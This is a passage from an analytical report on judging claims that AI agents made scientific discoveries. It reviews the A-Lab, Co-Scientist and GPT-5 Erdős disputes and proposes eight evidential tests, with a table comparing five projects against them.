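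The cost and speed of testing determine how many ideas agents can try. The shortened Riemann proof took only five hours to pass one of the most thorough checks, and an agent can check a single step far faster while it is working. Each experiment to test what ART does could take a biologist weeks. The diamond laboratory is somewhere in between, because a computer can send a new series of pulses to the same sample. The agents could therefore try two new schedules after the failed run without anyone making new material, whereas someone has to make each new catalyst or modified phage before testing it.

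The more certain earlier results are, the further agents can build on them. Rubinstein's check of the original Riemann proof covered 1,484,729 definitions and theorems. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, the proof would have only about a 23% chance of being sound. A chain of reasoning this long is possible only with an almost perfect verifier. Laboratory measurements are never that reliable, so scientists have to keep checking their conclusions with new experiments.

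A failed laboratory test is also harder to interpret than a failed proof step. When Lean rejects a step, the agent knows the step doesn't work as written. If the ART enzyme made no DNA in a test tube, it might be inactive, or it might need its partner protein or a different salt concentration. The agent would have to test these possibilities separately before rejecting the hypothesis.

Some biologists are trying to make answers to their field's problems easier to check. Torres describes a list of 12 hard problems in biology, each chosen because a standard laboratory could verify an answer within days to weeks. Such a list could speed up progress, but it leaves out questions that have no clear measurement to aim for. The function of the repeats beside the enzyme was such a question when the agent noticed them.

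## What a claim of autonomous discovery must show

Laboratory science has no equivalent of a proof checker, so a mistaken claim of discovery can go uncorrected for years. Disputes over A-Lab's new materials, Co-Scientist's explanation of how certain bacterial genes spread, and GPT-5's solutions to Erdős problems show what evidence those claims lacked.

### A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Machine-learning models proposed the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns, whose peaks depend on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged.

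Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. The most common problem was disorder, in which two or more elements randomly share the same positions in a crystal instead of each having its own. A-Lab's targets came from a database that lists only ordered structures, because disordered ones are hard to calculate. Leeman and colleagues think that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were known disordered compounds.

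For example, one target was an ordered oxide of magnesium and nickel. Its X-ray diffraction pattern should have had an extra peak near 21 degrees, but the sample's pattern lacked it and instead matched that of a random mixture of the two metals' oxides, which chemists had studied for years. For an oxide of lead, tin and antimony, the ordered and disordered forms have almost identical patterns, so X-ray diffraction alone couldn't show which one A-Lab had made.

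Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do (Chemistry World, 2024). In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 reported successes and finding the other four inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data.

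Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, since the calculations can't represent disorder. This is a reasonable test of whether the robots followed a good recipe, but often the material would have been new only if it had the predicted order. A-Lab probably did make most of its targets, which is a considerable feat of automation, but the claim that it made dozens of new materials has not held up.

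An independent chemist could have caught the problem by asking whether any known material would explain each diffraction pattern equally well. Leeman and colleagues also want composition measurements, preferably on a pure sample, because a good match to a pattern doesn't prove that a structure is correct.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) later used a stricter definition of success in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They tried to make 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or nearly stable. Only three were new compounds that formed a predicted stable structure. A fourth formed a new structure, but not the predicted one. Ten targets formed disordered versions.

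Even these researchers initially missed that other chemists had already reported three of their compounds. They found the earlier reports after a more thorough literature search. One of the three compounds was in the standard database of known crystals, although the database of predictions labelled it "theoretical".

### Hints in the papers that Co-Scientist read

Nobody disputes that Co-Scientist rediscovered that certain genetic elements use phage tails to spread between bacterial species. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had already found this but had not yet published it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the system returned five explanations within two days and ranked the correct one first. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had seen his files, and Google said it had not.

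The group had deliberately chosen a question it had already explored, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. This made the answer easy to check. But Co-Scientist had access to a paper the group published in 2023 about how these elements take phage tails. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later found that the elements could also pick up tails outside the cell.

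The system also had help framing the problem. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), it received Costa's research question, introduction and list of references. People who knew the answer had selected this background, so it may have steered the system toward that answer.

Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and credits Co-Scientist with putting the bits together. He also says, in an account carried by Fanatical Futurist (2025), that other AI systems failed to find the answer, some even when given the paper that described it. This is a good reply to the charge that Co-Scientist merely copied the answer, but it doesn't show that combining the bits was a large step, because the other systems may just have been weak.

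A better measure would be to give the same documents to microbiologists who don't know the result and count how many propose the same explanation. The system's other hypotheses may also be more informative, since nobody knew in advance whether they were right. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the Imperial group's paper with Google, reports that some of the five hypotheses led to new lines of research in the group's laboratories.

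In a prior-art search, specialists should therefore identify the closest earlier claims and say exactly what the new hypothesis adds. Checking whether the same conclusion has already been published is not enough. Co-Scientist's hypothesis was a real but fairly small advance on the 2023 paper.

### Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened. He lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he didn't know about.

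Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in the literature, but argued that this was still valuable because such searches are hard. He was right that they are valuable, since a mathematician could waste months on a problem that somebody solved decades ago in a paper with different terminology, but finding a published proof is a different achievement from devising one.

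A record of an agent's searches can help show whether it discovered a proof or retrieved an existing one. If the agent opened a paper containing the proof, it found the answer there. If it didn't, the model might still have memorised the proof during training, so specialists also need to search for earlier solutions.

The dispute is weak evidence of what AI can do now. Google DeepMind reports that its AlphaEvolve agent has since helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve Erdős problems that were actually open. The mistake in 2025 was to rely on a website's label instead of searching for prior work. A-Lab's team made a similar mistake when it chose compounds because a database marked them as theoretical.

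### Eight tests for a claim

These disputes suggest eight things to ask of anyone who claims that agents made a discovery:

- Independent characterisation: has someone outside the project confirmed what the agents made or measured, and ruled out known alternatives?
- Prior-art search: have specialists looked for earlier versions of the result in papers, patents and databases?
- Advance record: did the team write down the hypothesis and the criteria for success before the experiment?
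- Human log: is there a list of everything people did, including choosing background papers and picking among results?
- Attempts: how many hypotheses and experiments did the agents try, including failures?
- Traceable numbers: can a reader follow each reported number back to the raw output?
- Baseline: does the system do better than a simpler method with the same computing and experimental budget?
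- Replication: have people with no stake in the result repeated it?

A record of predictions made in advance would have exposed a problem with A-Lab's results. Leeman and colleagues found that, for eight compounds, the structure used to analyse the data was not the one originally predicted. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin (2026) did keep such a record for *AI-Research Agents in the Wild*. Before examining 25 new projects, they wrote down six proposed patterns in AI research software and what would count against each. They found none of the specified counterexamples in the 25 projects, but reported that other evidence contradicted one pattern and that a prediction about another had failed.

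A log of what people did matters even when a laboratory looks fully automatic. Two of the compounds first credited to A-Lab formed only after people had reground the powders and heated them again. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) explain that cancer specialists chose which of the system's 30 top-ranked drug suggestions to test. Those specialists deserve some of the credit for the drugs that worked.

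Publishing raw data makes a claim much easier to challenge. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct A-Lab's measurements from images of its graphs, and they acknowledge that the reconstructed data were less accurate than the originals.

Baselines can also change how impressive a result looks. A-Lab's most autonomous feature was a program that learned from failed syntheses and proposed better recipes. But 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds came from recipes that models had based on the literature, so the learning program was responsible for at most six. In Co-Scientist's liver project, Google DeepMind reports that two of the system's three drugs worked, while neither of the two chosen by Gary Peltz, a Stanford scientist, did. If the five drugs had been divided between the two lists at random, there would still have been a 30% chance that both working drugs ended up on Co-Scientist's.

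The tests support different parts of a claim. The prior-art search concerns novelty, the human log concerns autonomy, and the baseline shows whether the agents or their organisation added anything. Most of the other tests concern whether the result is true. None of the tests shows that the result is important, which depends on whether other people can use it.

### Why the number of attempts matters

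Suppose agents propose 1,000 hypotheses, of which 20 are true. A laboratory test passes 80% of the true ones (its power) and 5% of the false ones. It therefore passes 16 true hypotheses and 49 false ones, so only about 25% of the 65 that pass are true.

If the developers announce one of the 65 hypotheses that passed without mentioning the other 999 they tested, readers will probably think the evidence is much stronger than it is. Disclosing the total lets readers work out that about 50 hypotheses would have passed even if all 1,000 were false, which is not many fewer than the 65 that did.

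A second, independent test with the same error rates would pass about 13 of the 16 true hypotheses and two or three of the 49 false ones. About 84% of the remaining hypotheses would then be true. The general rule is easiest to see with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the test's power divided by its false-pass rate, which here is 0.80/0.05, or 16:

20/980 × 16 × 16 ≈ 5.2

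Odds of 5.2 to 1 are a probability of about 84%. A third independent pass would raise it to nearly 99%.

The gain depends on the tests making different errors. If the second test repeats the first one's errors exactly, the same 65 hypotheses pass and still 25% of them are true. If half of the 49 false passes come from a flaw that both tests have, the second test raises the proportion of passing hypotheses that are true to only about 33%.

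Running the same analysis software twice on one X-ray pattern confirms almost nothing, because the second run would probably repeat any error in the first. Measuring the sample's composition is a much better check, because any errors in that measurement would have different causes. When agents audit a paper by recalculating its numbers from a faulty output file, they also confirm almost nothing, because their results depend on the same faulty data.

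Reporting failures also helps other researchers estimate how often a method works. A-Lab's team listed the targets it failed to make and reported that only 30% of its 353 recipes produced their targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues also reported the outcome for all 34 of their compounds.

### Extra evidence for a chemical process

A new reaction can be a scientific discovery even if nobody ever builds a plant to use it. But if agents claim to have found a better industrial process, the eight tests aren't enough.

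The agents' measurements should first satisfy the material and energy balances. Suppose a reactor receives 100 moles of carbon dioxide an hour, and the agents detect 40 moles of carbon monoxide, the desired product, and 45 of unreacted carbon dioxide. If they ignored the missing 15 moles of carbon, all the reacted carbon dioxide would seem to have become carbon monoxide. The true share could be as low as 73% (40 out of 55), because the missing carbon may have formed an undetected by-product or a deposit on the catalyst.

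A closed balance doesn't always show where a product came from, either. In a test of the copper site from Cyber Academia, some carbon monoxide might come from the catalyst's carbon support. Chemists can check by feeding in carbon dioxide made with carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon, and seeing whether the carbon-13 appears in the carbon monoxide.

The process also has to keep working. A catalyst that loses 0.5% of its activity each day will look stable in an afternoon's test, but after 8,000 hours, roughly a year of plant operation, it will have less than a fifth of its activity left.

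Impurities can do similar damage. Suppose a plant feeds 1,000 moles of gas an hour to a catalyst with one mole of active sites, and one molecule in a million is a sulfur compound that permanently blocks a site. The sulfur compound could block every site within 1,000 hours, about six weeks. A laboratory using purified gas from a cylinder would never see the problem, so agents should test the catalyst with the feed that the plant will use.

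A reaction with a higher yield can still be a worse choice if it costs too much. The best robot-run condition in the TEMPO project used about eight molecules of TEMPO for each molecule of product. A drug company might accept this to make a few grams of a valuable compound, but a manufacturer would have to consider the price of the TEMPO and the cost of removing it.

A reaction's performance can also change with the size of the vessel. Going from the robot's 28.6-microlitre reactions to a 28.6-litre vessel of the same shape would increase the volume a million times but the surface area only 10,000 times. Each litre would have a hundredth as much surface to lose heat through, so a reaction that stays cool in a tiny well might overheat. Oxygen from the air would also reach the liquid less easily, which could matter a lot for a reaction that needs it to restore the copper. A pilot plant can reveal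 such problems before a company pays for a full-sized plant.

### Existing checklists and proposals

The checklist by Ding and colleagues overlaps with many of these tests. They also measured how often 24 research systems made five of its disclosures:

| Disclosure | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Where people were involved | 88% |
| Code | 83% |
| Number of attempts and how results were selected | 67% |
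| Random seeds or records of the runs | 38% |
| How novelty was checked | 38% |

The checklist also includes strong baselines, independent reviewers and hypotheses registered in advance, but Ding and colleagues didn't measure how common these were. The checklist is mainly for computational research, so it leaves out the laboratory characterisation that Leeman and colleagues want. It also doesn't require outside replication, which disclosure makes easier but can't replace.

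Of the 139 public repositories that Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin catalogued, 39 had no automatic way to accept or reject results. This figure overstates the problem because the catalogue includes software libraries and lists as well as working agents, and it didn't record human review separately.

Other proposals concern who will do the checking. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* recommends redesigning scientific institutions for verification and accountability. Google DeepMind wants governments to open more public laboratories to researchers testing AI-generated ideas, and it funds independent scientists to test hypotheses developed with its agents. These tests will probably produce useful results, but replication would be more convincing if someone with no stake in Co-Scientist's success paid for it.

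Torres reports that nine mathematicians, none of them paid by AI companies, are advising OpenAI on how to release a large batch of results. This arrangement, which mathematicians set up, is promising, but specialists' time is likely to be the main limit on such work. Torres also cites figures showing that mathematics submissions to a major preprint server rose by about 79% in the year to August 2026, while the supply of expert referees did not change.

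### Papers by people fail these tests too

One could object that few human papers would pass all eight tests. Ding and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 18 published studies involving LLMs, in which none of the studies that could be run was fully reproduced. They also cite evidence from 17 scientific fields of data leakage, where information from the test data gets into a model's training. Most published experiments have no registered hypothesis and no independent replication, yet scientists still make discoveries.

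This is a good reason not to treat a missing test as proof that a result is false. It would also be unfair to reject an agent's paper for faults that reviewers routinely excuse in human work. But a claim of autonomous discovery is also a claim that AI did the important work. Most human papers make no such claim, and only a record of who did what can support it.

Agents can also meet some of the tests much more easily than people can. Software can automatically save every prompt, failed run and change of plan, whereas a chemist may not remember every idea they abandoned over a year. And agents can produce hundreds of papers in a few weeks, so even a modest error rate could overwhelm the people who check them.

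It is sensible to require every project to keep the records that are easy to keep, and to reserve specialist searches and outside replication for the results that seem most important. A company that publicly announces a discovery should expect to need both a specialist search and outside replication.

### Five projects compared

The table applies the tests to five of the projects described earlier. "Not shown" means the project has provided no evidence on that point, not that it has failed the test. The diamond laboratory has the best advance record, the 936-agent study has the most traceable numbers, and the TEMPO project has the strongest prior-art search. None of the five has been independently replicated.

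| Test | Cyber Academia | Molecule.one: TEMPO | Molecule.one: nitrogen deletion | 936-agent study | Quantum-spin laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent characterisation | No; nobody made the proposed catalyst | Partly; project chemists repeated 14 reactions by hand | Not shown | Partly; agents audited one another | Partly; the laboratory's own controls |
| Prior-art search | No; the copper site was already known | Yes, for a narrow claim | Partly; catalogues of products | Weak; mostly LLM novelty scores | Partly; agents compared five earlier works |
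| Advance record | Not shown | Partly; the plan changed before the experiment | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| Human log | Not shown | Partly; an edited summary | Not shown | Partly; rules for operators and public chat logs | Partly; the human brief and safety limits |
| Attempts | Partly; dialogue rounds but not proposals | Mostly; reactions and tested proposals | Not shown | Mostly; failed studies included | Mostly; rejected ideas and failed runs included |
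| Traceable numbers | Not shown | No; raw robot data not released | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| Baseline | Partly; earlier versions of the town | Partly; the same reaction without TEMPO | Not shown | Partly; human papers, but no single agent | Partly; simple interpolation, but no single agent |
| Replication | None | None reported by June 2026 | None yet | None by outsiders | None |
| Evidence for an industrial process | None | None at industrial scale | Not shown | Not applicable | Not applicable |
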